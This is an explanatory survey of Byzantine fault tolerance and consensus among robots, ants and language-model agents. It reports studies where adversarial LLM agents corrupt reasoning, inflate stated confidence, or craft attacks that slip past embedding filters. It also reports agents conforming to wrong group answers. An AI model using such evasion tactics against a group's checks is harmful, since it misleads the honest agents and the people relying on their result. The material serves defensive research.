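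No voting rule can correct an error that every agent makes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy. A statistical model built from the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2% of problems. Effective votes, which are also calculated from pairwise correlations, may therefore understate how often a whole group fails at once.

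Choosing different models slightly reduces the number of wrong answers that a majority agrees on. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but the reduction was only 0.2 per 100 questions on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, partly because the diverse groups failed to reach a majority on 5.5 more questions per 100.

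A group can also change how many votes it requires. Li and Hai (2026) tested this in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, using 174,384 votes from 28 models on four yes-or-no screening benchmarks. Choosing the threshold according to how serious each kind of mistake is reduced losses by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. Doing so while ignoring correlations between the models' errors reduced them by 12.9%, so most of the benefit came from weighing the seriousness of mistakes. Li and Hai also show that when errors are shared, adding voters cannot reduce a majority's error rate below a fixed floor.

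### Members that send different falsehoods

A majority vote also depends on every agent counting the same votes. Suppose five robots vote on whether a staircase is safe. Two vote yes and two vote no. The fifth is Byzantine, and sends a yes to the yes voters and a no to the no voters. The other four count correctly, but the yes voters get three to two in favour and take the stairs, while the no voters get three to two against and stay away.

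Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out when a group can prevent this. They required all the working agents to end up with the same list of everyone's values, and the entries for working agents to be correct. In a fully connected network, where each agent can send messages directly to every other, this is possible only if

*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1

where *N* is the number of agents and *B* is the number of Byzantine agents. According to Lamport's note on the paper by Pease and colleagues, engineers had generally assumed until then that a system of three computers could tolerate one faulty one.

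Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, explain why three agents are not enough. Suppose robot 1 tells robots 2 and 3 which staircase to use, and they then compare what they heard. Robot 2 hears "east" from robot 1, but robot 3 reports having heard "west". Two situations fit what robot 2 has received:

- Robot 1 works properly and sent "east" to both, and robot 3 is lying about it. Robot 2 should go east, because it has to follow an order from a working robot.
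- Robot 1 is Byzantine and sent "east" to robot 2 and "west" to robot 3, which is reporting truthfully.

Robot 2 cannot tell these situations apart, so it must go east in both. By the same reasoning, robot 3 must go west whenever robot 1 tells it to. In the second situation, the two working robots therefore take different staircases. More rounds of messages don't help, because the Byzantine robot can keep its messages consistent. The argument extends to larger groups. If 3*B* agents could cope with *B* Byzantine ones, three agents could each simulate a third of that group and cope with one Byzantine agent, which is impossible.

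A fourth robot solves the problem. Robot 1 sends its order to the other three, they tell one another what they received, and each follows the majority of its three reports. If robot 4 is Byzantine and misreports an order to go east, robot 2 still receives "east" from robots 1 and 3. If robot 1 is Byzantine and sends "east" to one robot and "west" to the other two, each of the three ends up with one "east" and two "west" reports, so all go west.

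The procedure requires every message to arrive, every receiver to know who sent it, and every agent to notice when a message is missing. The number of messages also grows quickly. Four robots need nine messages to agree on one robot's order, while ten robots, three of them possibly Byzantine, need 3,609 messages over four rounds.

Digital signatures, codes that only the sender can produce but anyone can check, remove the 3*B* + 1 limit because an agent can no longer misreport what another agent sent. Pease and colleagues show that the honest agents (those that follow the rules) can then agree on one list however many agents are Byzantine. An agent can still sign false information of its own, so a majority vote over that list needs more honest agents than Byzantine ones, or at least 2*B* + 1 agents in total.

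Agreement does not guarantee a correct result. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in its own protocol, in which language-model agents vote on whether evidence supports a scientific claim. Eight honest agents voted five to three that the evidence was insufficient. Two Byzantine agents voted that it supported the claim, and the published rule broke the five-to-five tie in favour of "support". The group therefore certified the verdict of the honest minority, even though all the rules worked as designed. The revised protocol requires a lead of at least one vote.

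### Losing members and resisting Byzantine ones

Ten agents can tolerate three Byzantine members, because 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. If three members stop, the remaining seven can tolerate only two. A group that has lost three honest members and still contains three Byzantine ones is below the limit, although it could have handled either problem alone. To tolerate *L* losses and *B* Byzantine agents at the same time, a group must start with

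*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1 + *L*

A group needs 13 agents to tolerate three stopped agents and three Byzantine ones, provided the survivors know which members have stopped. If they cannot tell a stopped agent from a Byzantine one, they must allow for six Byzantine agents, which requires 19 agents in total.

Failover therefore affects how well a group resists false information. Replacing a stopped member with a healthy one restores the margin. Excluding a Byzantine member also helps, because a group of ten with three Byzantine members becomes a group of nine with two, which is within the limit. But if a false alarm leads the group of ten to exclude an honest member, three of the remaining nine are Byzantine and the guarantee no longer holds.

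### Trimming filters

When agents have to agree on a number, such as a temperature or a meeting point, they can discard extreme values without working out who sent them. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, trace the method to earlier work on approximate agreement, in which the agents' values only have to end up close together. In a fully connected group, each agent repeats these steps:

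1. It collects everyone's proposals, including its own.
2. It sorts them.
3. It drops the *B* lowest and the *B* highest.
4. It averages the rest and proposes the result in the next round.

Suppose seven robots propose 0, 18, 20, 21, 22, 24 and 50, and the group allows for two Byzantine members. Each robot drops the two lowest values, 0 and 18, and the two highest, 24 and 50, keeps 20, 21 and 22, and moves to 21. A plain average would give 22.1. If the proposal of 50 were 5,000 instead, the plain average would rise above 700, but the filter's result would still be 21.

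The filter guarantees only that every value it keeps lies within the range of the honest proposals. If it keeps a false value, it has dropped two values above that one and two below. At most one of the other values is false, so at least one honest value lies on each side. The filter does not identify the false values, and in this example it probably discards two honest proposals, 18 and 24, along with the two extreme ones.

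A Byzantine agent can still influence the result by proposing a value inside the honest range. Suppose the five honest robots propose 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24, and both Byzantine robots propose 24. The filter keeps 21, 22 and 24, and the result is 22.3. If both propose 18, the result is 19.7. If they send 24 to some robots and 18 to others, the honest robots can disagree by at most 2.7 after the first round, compared with an initial spread of 6, and the disagreement shrinks further in later rounds.

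That influence matters when honest agents disagree widely, because a Byzantine agent then has a wider range to exploit. The filter can also remove the only correct proposal. If only one robot has been near the fire, its temperature reading is an outlier, and its teammates will discard it as they would a false one.

Accepting approximate agreement does not reduce the number of agents required. Lamport and colleagues proved that it also takes at least 3*B* + 1.

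### Networks with few links

In many groups, each agent can communicate with only a few others. Engineers often describe such networks by their *connectivity*, the smallest number of agents whose removal would cut the network in two. LeBlanc and colleagues show that engineers cannot tell from connectivity whether a trimming filter will work.

Trimming extreme values can prevent agreement even when every robot works properly. For example, eight robots might form two groups of four, with each robot linked to the other three in its group and to one robot in the other group. The first group proposes 10 and the second proposes 20. If every robot trims one value from each end, each discards the only value from the other group, and no robot ever changes its value. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes this failure in general form. The network's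 connectivity is 4, which is enough for methods that use knowledge of the whole network to reach agreement despite one Byzantine robot.

LeBlanc and colleagues introduced *r*-robustness to describe what a trimming filter needs. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, define it in two steps:

- A set of agents is *r*-reachable if at least one of its members has at least *r* neighbours outside the set.
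- A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-empty sets of agents with no member in common, at least one set is *r*-reachable.

In an *r*-robust network, given any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least *r* neighbours outside its group. The network of eight robots is only 1-robust, because each robot has only one neighbour outside its group. If every honest agent has at most *F* Byzantine neighbours, trimming *F* values from each end works in any network that is at least (2*F* + 1)-robust, so 3-robustness is enough when each honest agent has at most one Byzantine neighbour.

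A fully connected network of *n* agents has the highest possible robustness, *n*/2 rounded up, so five fully connected agents are 3-robust. Each newcomer that links to any three existing members keeps the network 3-robust. A group of 20 built this way has 55 links, compared with 190 if it were fully connected. This saving matters for language-model teams because every link adds to the cost of each round (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*).

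Agent loss also reduces this margin. When an agent stops, each remaining agent loses at most one neighbour, so *r* falls by at most 1. A network that must survive two losses and still handle one Byzantine neighbour per agent is safe if it starts out 5-robust.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Seven fully connected agents are 4-robust, which guarantees protection against only one Byzantine agent, although the 3*B* + 1 limit allows two. Calculating *r* for an existing network is also coNP-complete, and known exact methods quickly become too slow as networks grow. Designers can avoid the calculation by building networks whose robustness they know in advance. Lee and Panagou, for example, give constructions that reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links.

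### Language models that have to agree on a number

These guarantees apply to agents that follow a fixed rule, and language models may not. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (March 2026), Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents running on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models from 2025. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, it sent everyone a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

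Only 41.6% of the runs without Byzantine agents succeeded. The rate was 67.4% for the 14B model and 15.8% for the 8B model, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. A warning that Byzantine agents might be present was enough to lower the 14B model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. A very short program that had each agent choose the lowest proposal would have succeeded every time, because all the agents received the same proposals.

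Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on the 14B model, with 25 runs per setting. Even one Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. Most groups ran out of time without agreeing, and they rarely settled on a bad number. The stopping rule may have contributed, since all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round when four of the twelve agents were Byzantine.

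In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (June 2026), Anand and Pappas tested whether a trimming filter would help. They used Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model from 2024, for 15 honest agents and a varying number of Byzantine ones. Some Byzantine agents were told to push the numbers up and others to push them down. In the filtered runs, a program removed the *B* lowest and *B* highest proposals before each honest agent read the rest and chose its next number.

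With 15 honest agents, the 3*B* + 1 limit allows up to seven Byzantine agents. In the main test, with 30 trials per setting, unfiltered groups often failed to reach agreement with far fewer Byzantine agents than that, while filtered groups agreed in about 100% of trials. The table shows the percentage of groups that agreed in a smaller test, with ten trials per cell. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

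| Temperature | No Byzantine agents, no filter | Two Byzantine, no filter | Two Byzantine, filter | Four Byzantine, no filter | Four Byzantine, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

The unfiltered results are noisy. With two Byzantine agents at a temperature of 0.5, the success rate ranged from 10% to 70% across batches of ten trials, some of which had more rounds. A perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72% in ten trials, or about 89% in 30. Even so, the difference between 0 or 10% and 100% is too large to be chance.

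The filter also worked when Anand and Pappas set it to remove six values from each end although the group had only four, two or no Byzantine agents. With none, agreement rose from 60% to 100%. Part of the benefit therefore comes from narrowing the choice rather than from blocking false values, since cutting fifteen proposals to the middle three leaves the agents little to disagree about.

Both studies used weaker opponents than the theorem allows for. Their Byzantine agents had to send the same message to everyone, so they could not use the tactic that makes three agents insufficient. According to Lee and Panagou, a fully connected network can withstand any minority of Byzantine agents under that restriction. This probably helps explain why the filter kept working beyond the 3*B* + 1 limit in Anand and Pappas's test. Anand and Pappas attribute the result to the Byzantine agents' extreme proposals,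 which the filter is designed to remove, and warn that proposals inside the honest range could evade it. The Byzantine agents were not told about the filter, so they had no reason to try this.

The filter made little difference in a further test on a network with fewer links, because the unfiltered agents agreed most of the time. Anand and Pappas attribute this agreement to the network's robustness, but unfiltered agents did badly on a fully connected network, which is even more robust. Shorter lists of proposals may explain it better.

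Neither study tested a large model, and agreeing on an arbitrary number is much simpler than agreeing on a plan. Because no answer was better than any other, the results show only whether agents can reach agreement. They don't show whether voting or filtering would lead agents to correct answers.

### Agreement on text

Explanations can't be sorted like numbers, so some filters for text use an embedding model, which represents each text as a point so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and discard the points far from the centre. Xu and colleagues found that this method fails when honest agents write freely. Their filter accepted answers within an angle of 0.65 radians of the centre. A tenth of the honest explanations were more than 0.99 radians away, while typical attacks, which kept the verdict but corrupted the reasoning, were 0.58 to 0.85 radians away. About 90% of the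 attacks written to evade the filter passed.

The embedding filter caught at most 8% of the attacks. A simpler filter that compared wording caught 38 to 80% while rejecting 5% of honest answers. Requiring a stricter output format helped more, because it made the honest answers about twenty times less spread out and left the attacks as far from them as before. Another option is Self-Anchored Consensus (Lee, Yun and colleagues), in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers and discards the worst.

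### Several reviewers before a lesson enters memory

Agents can also vote on what the group should remember. Many language-model agents store lessons from past tasks, and an agent that misunderstands why it failed can store bad advice. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules prohibit. After the payment fails, the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again.

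Their framework, EDV (Execute–Distill–Verify), builds the memory in three stages:

1. Two different models each attempt the same task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons.
3. The first two models review each lesson separately against the records of all four attempts. A lesson enters memory only if both approve it.

Zhu and colleagues had people judge which proposed lessons in a set of retail customer-service tasks were correct, then compared several rules for accepting lessons. The models were MiniMax-M2.1, Mimo-V2-Flash and GLM-4.7.

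| Rule | Stored lessons that are correct | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| First reviewer only | 90.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Second reviewer only | 91.7% | 88.0% | 68.0% |
| Both must approve | 96.5% | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| Random choice of the same number | 80.0% | 68.0% | 32.0% |

The two reviewers seem to have made largely different mistakes. One approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other 32%. If their errors were independent, both would have approved 12.8% of the wrong lessons, and they actually both approved 12%. This is much better than Kohli's results would suggest, perhaps because the reviewers had records of what happened instead of only a question. But Zhu and colleagues do not report the number of lessons, and the percentages would fit a pool of 125 with only 25 wrong ones, too few to establish independence.

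Wrong lessons affected later work. When an agent retrieved one, it repeated the error in 50% of 60 runs and completed the task in 40%. Removing the lesson lowered the error rate to 30% and raised the success rate to 55%. Correcting it instead lowered errors to 20% and raised success to 65%.

The review stage improved overall performance slightly. With MiniMax-M2.1 using the finished memory on the retail tasks, the success rate was 88.6% with review and 87.1% without it. EDV with a single model in all the roles reached 86.6 to 87.1%. Zhu and colleagues give no spread for these figures. Letting one agent write its own lessons led to a success rate of 82.9%, and the full process used 1.85 times as many tokens to build the memory.

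The reviewers read existing records and do not rerun the task to test a lesson. They also review lessons from their own attempts, so they can repeat a misunderstanding they share with the model that wrote the lesson.

Unanimous approval protects the memory from corruption but makes it vulnerable to agent loss. If each reviewer is independently available 90% of the time, both are available only 81% of the time, and no lesson can enter memory without both. A Byzantine reviewer could not admit a wrong lesson alone, but it could block every correct one. If a third reviewer of similar quality joined and any two approvals were enough, one silent or Byzantine reviewer could no longer block a lesson that the other two approved. If the reviewers' errors were independent, the memory would then keep about 97% of the correct lessons instead of 82%, but it would also admit about 30% of the wrong ones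 instead of 12%.

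## Checking shared information against private memory

Voting and trimming compare the answers of several agents. A robot that finds a chalk cross on a door while out of radio range has no other answers to compare. Voting also does not help if every voter has read the same false entry. In such cases, a robot's own memory may be the only other evidence it has.

### How much weight a memory deserves

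Suppose a robot remembers seeing someone in a room, but a cross on the door marks the room as clear. If a source is right with probability *p*, the weight of its evidence is its *log-odds*:

*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A source that is right half the time has a weight of 0, and more reliable sources have higher weights. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand and the sources make their errors independently, the robot can add up the weights for each answer and choose the one with the larger total. A memory that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85, and a trace that is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39. The robot should therefore trust the cross over its memory, although there is still a 37% chance that someone is in the room.

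When some traces are corrupted, robots give less weight to all of them, because a robot cannot tell whether a particular trace is damaged.

| State of the traces | Reliability of a trace | Weight | Compared with a memory that weighs 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 80% | 1.39 | One trace outweighs the memory |
| Half replaced at random | 65% | 0.62 | The memory outweighs one trace but not two independent ones (1.24) |
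| Half inverted | 50% | 0 | Traces carry no information |
| Three-quarters inverted | 35% | −0.62 | Each trace is evidence for the opposite of what it marks |

Random marks are right half the time, so replacing half the traces with them gives an average accuracy of (80 + 50)/2 = 65%. Inverted marks are right only 20% of the time, which brings the average down to 50%.

A robot with one memory and one trace does best by following whichever has more weight. When the traces are undamaged, robots with and without a memory are both right 80% of the time. When half the traces are random, a robot with a memory is right 70% of the time and a robot without one 65%. When half are inverted, a robot with a memory is still right 70% of the time, but a robot without one is right only 50%. Robots with a memory have a resilience score of 0.88 for both types of damage, while robots without one score 0.81 for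 random traces and 0.63 for inverted traces.

The robot gets this protection only if it knows that the traces have become less reliable. Otherwise it will keep giving them a weight of 1.39 and following them. It could estimate their reliability from how often they match its memory. If its memory is right 70% of the time and the traces are independently right 80% of the time, the two agree on 62% of questions. Agreement falls to 56% when half the traces are random. The robot would need about 260 comparisons to detect a drop that small at two standard errors. If it could open the doors and see which traces were right, it would need only about 30. The patience counter that Aswale and colleagues gave their simulated ants also uses outcomes, tracking whether a trail has led to food.

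Adding the weights also requires the memory to be independent of the trace. If the robot remembers the room as clear because it read the cross an hour ago, adding 0.85 to 1.39 counts one camera reading twice. Khushiyant's foragers have this problem because traces change the strength of their memories. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) describes a method that avoids it when agents' memories conflict. The method groups memories by the evidence they came from, so copying a piece of evidence into more memories doesn't give it more influence. It then weights each piece by whether an agent observed it directly, how reliable that agent has been, and what type of source it came from.

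The memory also has to be recent. If a room has a 2% chance per step of switching between occupied and empty, a memory that starts out 70% reliable is 65% reliable after 7 steps and 60% reliable after 17. A fresh trace from the half-random set would then outweigh it.

Finally, a robot can check a trace against its memory only if both concern the same fact. A robot that remembers only that a staircase leads to the third floor has no reason to doubt a trace indicating that the staircase is blocked.

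### How sensible copying discards evidence

An agent that weighs its evidence correctly can still harm the group by hiding that evidence from later agents. Two economics papers from 1992 explained how this happens: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and a paper on fads and customs by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) defines an *information cascade* as a situation in which an agent's decision no longer depends on its private evidence.

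Suppose that only the west one of two staircases is safe. Robots choose a staircase one at a time. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and sees which staircase the earlier robots took but not why. If the combined evidence favors neither staircase, a robot follows its private evidence.

| Robot | Its own evidence | Log-odds from earlier choices | Total in favour of east | Choice |
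|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East | 0 | 0.85 | East |
| 2 | East | 0.85 | 1.69 | East |
| 3 | West | 1.69 | 0.85 | East |
| 4 | West | 1.69 | 0.85 | East |
| 5 | West | 1.69 | 0.85 | East |

Later robots can infer from the first two choices what those robots had found. The third robot would have gone east whatever it had found, so the fourth learns nothing from its choice, and the log-odds from earlier choices stay at 1.69 for every robot that follows. Three of the five robots had evidence for the west staircase. If the robots had shared their evidence instead of only their choices, the fifth would have gone west.

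The first two robots are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the next pair starts over. The line therefore ends up on the wrong staircase in 9/58 of cases (15.5%), however long it is. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) calls this outcome a pessimism trap. A group in a cascade is right 84.5% of the time, only slightly more often than a majority vote of five independent robots. A majority vote of 101 would almost never be wrong.

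Counting every choice as independent evidence makes the error worse. After twenty robots have gone east, a robot that adds 0.85 for each of them gets a total weight of 17 and will ignore almost all of its own observations. The correct weight is still 1.69. A robot that uses the correct weight will go west if its own evidence points west and is 90% reliable, since that evidence has a weight of 2.20. Its choice then gives the robots behind it new information. A few well-informed members that act on their own evidence can therefore end a cascade.

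*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models herd in this way. Agents took turns to pick four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one independent group saw nothing of earlier choices, eight groups saw how many recommendations each song had, and eight saw these counts with the songs sorted by popularity. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in the sorted groups predicted a song's later popularity there better than its popularity in the independent group did.

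Hashemi and colleagues compared these results with a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. In 15 of the 16 human groups that saw download counts, later choices moved closer to the independent ranking. The language-model groups did not consistently correct themselves this way, and in the sorted groups the average change was close to zero. The comparison is loose because the people listened to the music and could choose how many songs to try. Taste in songs also has no right answer, so the experiment measures how far a group strays from its members' independent choices rather than how often it is wrong.

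More capable models strayed less from the independent choices. In the sorted groups, the rank correlation between capability score and distance from those choices was −0.85, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports the opposite for agents that decide one after another. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. The results may differ because Hashemi's agents saw only counts, whereas in the position paper's explanation, agents are swayed by the persuasive explanations that large models write.

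### Ants that remember the way

Ants often have to choose between their own memory of a route to food and a pheromone trail left by other workers. Researchers can test this choice at a fork where the ant remembers food on one branch and the trail leads down the other.

Memory influences the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, more strongly than pheromone trails do. *Effect of Trail Bifurcation Asymmetry and Pheromone Presence or Absence* (Forster, Czaczkes and colleagues, 2014) compares results from its own experiment and an earlier one. Ants that relied on route memory chose the correct branch 75 to 95% of the time, while ants that had only pheromone chose the marked branch 61 to 84% of the time. After three visits, 95% of ants took the correct branch. When a trail contradicted their memory, 82 to 100% of the ants went back to where they had found food. A trail laid by twenty ants influenced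 them no more than a trail laid by one.

In the giant tropical ant *Paraponera clavata*, experience affects whether an ant follows pheromone or its own memory. *Combining social and private information* (Freas, Buehlmann and Spetch, 2026) describes a field experiment in which researchers placed a Y-shaped maze on a trail, with sugar at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. Returning ants marked the paper floor of the sugar arm. The researchers then swapped the papers, so that the pheromone led to the wrong arm. Most inexperienced ants followed the pheromone, while most experienced ants went where they had found sugar before.

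Not every species behaves this way. *Regulation of Ant Foraging* (Kolay, Boulay and d'Ettorre, 2020) sorts the species in earlier conflict experiments as follows.

| In a conflict, most ants follow | Species |
|---|---|
| Memory | *Lasius niger*, *Formica lugubris*, *Paraponera clavata*, *Acromyrmex subterraneus* |
| The trail | *Linepithema humile* (the Argentine ant), *Atta cephalotes*, *Atta laevigata*, *Acromyrmex octospinosus* |
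| Neither consistently | *Iridomyrmex purpureus* |

The two *Acromyrmex* species have opposite entries, so close relatives can differ. The entry for *Iridomyrmex purpureus* may also depend on how much the ants had learned. Freas and colleagues report an experiment in which these ants followed the trail at first and switched to visual cues once they knew the route.

Ants also change which source they follow when one becomes less reliable. In dim light, where visual memory is less useful, garden ants laid more pheromone and followed it more often when it conflicted with their memory. Freas and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers punished garden ants for taking whichever arm of a maze had a pheromone trail. The ants stopped preferring the marked arm but never came to avoid it, although they did learn to avoid an arm marked with another smell. In terms of log-odds, the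 weight they gave the trail fell to zero but not below. A colony of such ants could learn to ignore useless trails but could not exploit trails that were wrong more often than right.

Czaczkes, Beckwith and colleagues (2019), in *The multi-dimensional nature of information drives prioritization of private over social information*, suggest that ants prefer memory to trails because it contains more information. A forager remembers both where the food is and how good it is, but a trail gives a direction and little reliable information about quality. To test this, the researchers added a tiny drop of good food as a sign that better food was available. Without the drop, 60% of the ants followed their memory, but when it was present, 75% followed the trail. The ants' memory was still accurate, but it was no longer a guide to the best food.

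*Conditional Use of Social and Private Information Guides House-Hunting Ants* (Cronin, 2013) studied a higher-stakes decision. Cronin destroyed the nests of *Myrmecina nipponica* colonies, each with 14 to 65 ants, forcing them to move. A first group of ants moved through a central chamber to one of two new nests, leaving a trail. Cronin then replaced everything except the chamber and made a second group move through it.

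When the two nests were identical, the second group chose the nest at the end of the trail in 17 of 18 trials. In a separate test with only one nest available, colonies found it in 2 minutes on average with a trail and 14 minutes without, and the whole move took 62 minutes instead of 98.

Cronin next led the trail to the worse of two nests. Without trails, all twelve colonies had chosen a damp nest over a dry one, ten of twelve had chosen a dark nest over a light one, and nine of twelve had chosen a narrow entrance over a wide one. When a trail led to the dry nest, all twelve colonies still moved into the damp one. More colonies chose light nests and nests with wide entrances when trails led to them, but this effect was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.042) when Cronin pooled the two tests.

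The log-odds rule predicts this pattern, since a trail of fixed weight should change a weak preference but not a strong one. However, the colonies got their private information by inspecting the nests, not from memory. Ants visited both nests in every trial, so those that rejected the dry nest could lay a competing trail to the damp one. In a different experiment that Cronin cites, house-hunting *Temnothorax* ants relied on their memory of the route when researchers reversed the chemical marks in their arena.

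### Language models that give up correct answers

Language-model agents can read their teammates' reasons instead of relying on a pheromone trail, but they still often abandon correct answers when the group disagrees. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that an agent was most likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when no other agent had agreed with it.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested whether an agent's record of its own earlier answer helps it resist its teammates' wrong answer. Each agent first answered a question alone, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. If it was right, three scripted teammates all gave the same wrong answer, and the agent answered again. In one version, it could see its earlier answer. In another, it saw only a note that it had submitted an answer. In a third, it had not answered before.

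| Model | Gave in with its answer visible | Gave in with its answer hidden | Gave in with no earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

In three of the four models, agents were less likely to give in to their teammates when they could see their own earlier answer. The effect was very large for Qwen3.5-4B. The question and the teammates' statements were the same whether the earlier answer was visible or hidden, so seeing it must have caused the difference. The answer probably worked more as an anchor than as evidence, since it gave the agent no new information about the question.

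By contrast, Llama gave in to its teammates more often when it could see its own answer. Ni and Zou used a different prompt format for Llama that presented the teammates' statements as a user's message, and models trained to be helpful may defer to users. All four models were fairly small, and the questions covered only facts that each model knew.

An agent is sometimes right to give in to its teammates. If three independent teammates are each right 70% of the time and all disagree with an agent, it should hold its position only if it is more than 93% sure. The agent makes a mistake when it treats teammates as independent even though they run on the same model or have read the same entry, and it usually cannot tell whether this is the case.

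Ni and Zou also searched the models' internal activations for the fact linking the question to its answer (Spain in the example). In all four models, agents that gave in while their earlier answer was hidden still represented that fact. Artificially strengthening it restored the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated place, but had no effect in Gemma or Llama. An agent that has publicly agreed with the group can therefore still hold the correct information. But voting on the agents' internal answers did not improve accuracy. When three copies of a model debated freely, a majority vote on their stated answers after the first round was at least as accurate as one on their internal answers in every model.

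In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), reading teammates' reasoning helped agents about as often as it hurt them. The paper identified 487 cases on MMLU-Pro, a difficult academic test, in which an agent kept its answer after reconsidering alone and after seeing its teammates' answers, but changed it after reading their reasoning. The agent went from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

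The same study gave GPT-4o wrong messages on questions where it had seemed easy to mislead. The model adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when the message gave no reasoning, 78.2% when the reasoning was irrelevant or invalid, and 87.0% when the reasoning was wrong but specific to the question. These rates would be lower on ordinary questions, but they suggest that GPT-4o is more likely to adopt a wrong answer that comes with an explanation, even a bad one.

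One response is to give each agent a fixed amount of self-reliance. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a single number to balance an agent's own judgement against its neighbours'. The log-odds calculation shows that the right balance changes when shared information becomes corrupted, which a fixed setting cannot account for.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Another response is to make agents judge each message by its content. In Self-Anchored Consensus, published in May 2026, agents follow these steps:

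1. Each agent answers the question alone and scores its own answer from 0 to 1 for correctness.
2. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
3. It scores every answer it receives with its own model, ignoring any confidence that the sender states.
4. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the *F* lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
5. It writes a new answer from its old one and those that remain, with their scores, and then scores the result. It may keep its old answer.

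The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for *T* rounds. Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With *F* = 3, it discards the three lowest-scoring answers and keeps those scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. A Byzantine agent cannot raise its own score by claiming to be certain.

With *n* agents and *T* rounds, the protocol makes *n*(1 + 2*T*) model calls per question, because each agent makes one call at the start and two in every round. Seven agents running for six rounds make 91 calls.

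Lee and colleagues compared it with CP-WBFT, a method that relies on the confidence senders report. In the first two tests below, each team had four strong agents, two weak ones and one Byzantine agent that sent a weak model's answers with a stated confidence of 100%. In the third, each team had four strong agents and three Byzantine ones. All the agents could communicate directly with one another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

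| Test and strong model | Method | Strong agents, before and after | Weak agents, before and after | Majority vote of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems, gpt-4o-mini | CP-WBFT | 81 → 50 | 23 → 49 | 43 |
| | Self-Anchored Consensus | 81 → 78 | 26 → 34 | 80 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | CP-WBFT | 68 → 47 | 44 → 47 | 47 |
| | Self-Anchored Consensus | 68 → 72 | 42 → 55 | 74 |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6-sol | CP-WBFT | 100 → 10 | none | 10 |
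| | Self-Anchored Consensus | 100 → 93 | none | 93 |

On the 100 MATH problems, the majority vote of all seven agents, including the Byzantine one, reached 80% accuracy when agents judged the content of shared information and 43% when they trusted stated confidence. The four strong agents finished at 78% and 50%, respectively. Trusting stated confidence let one dishonest agent lower the accuracy of the strong agents, and judging the content mostly prevented this.

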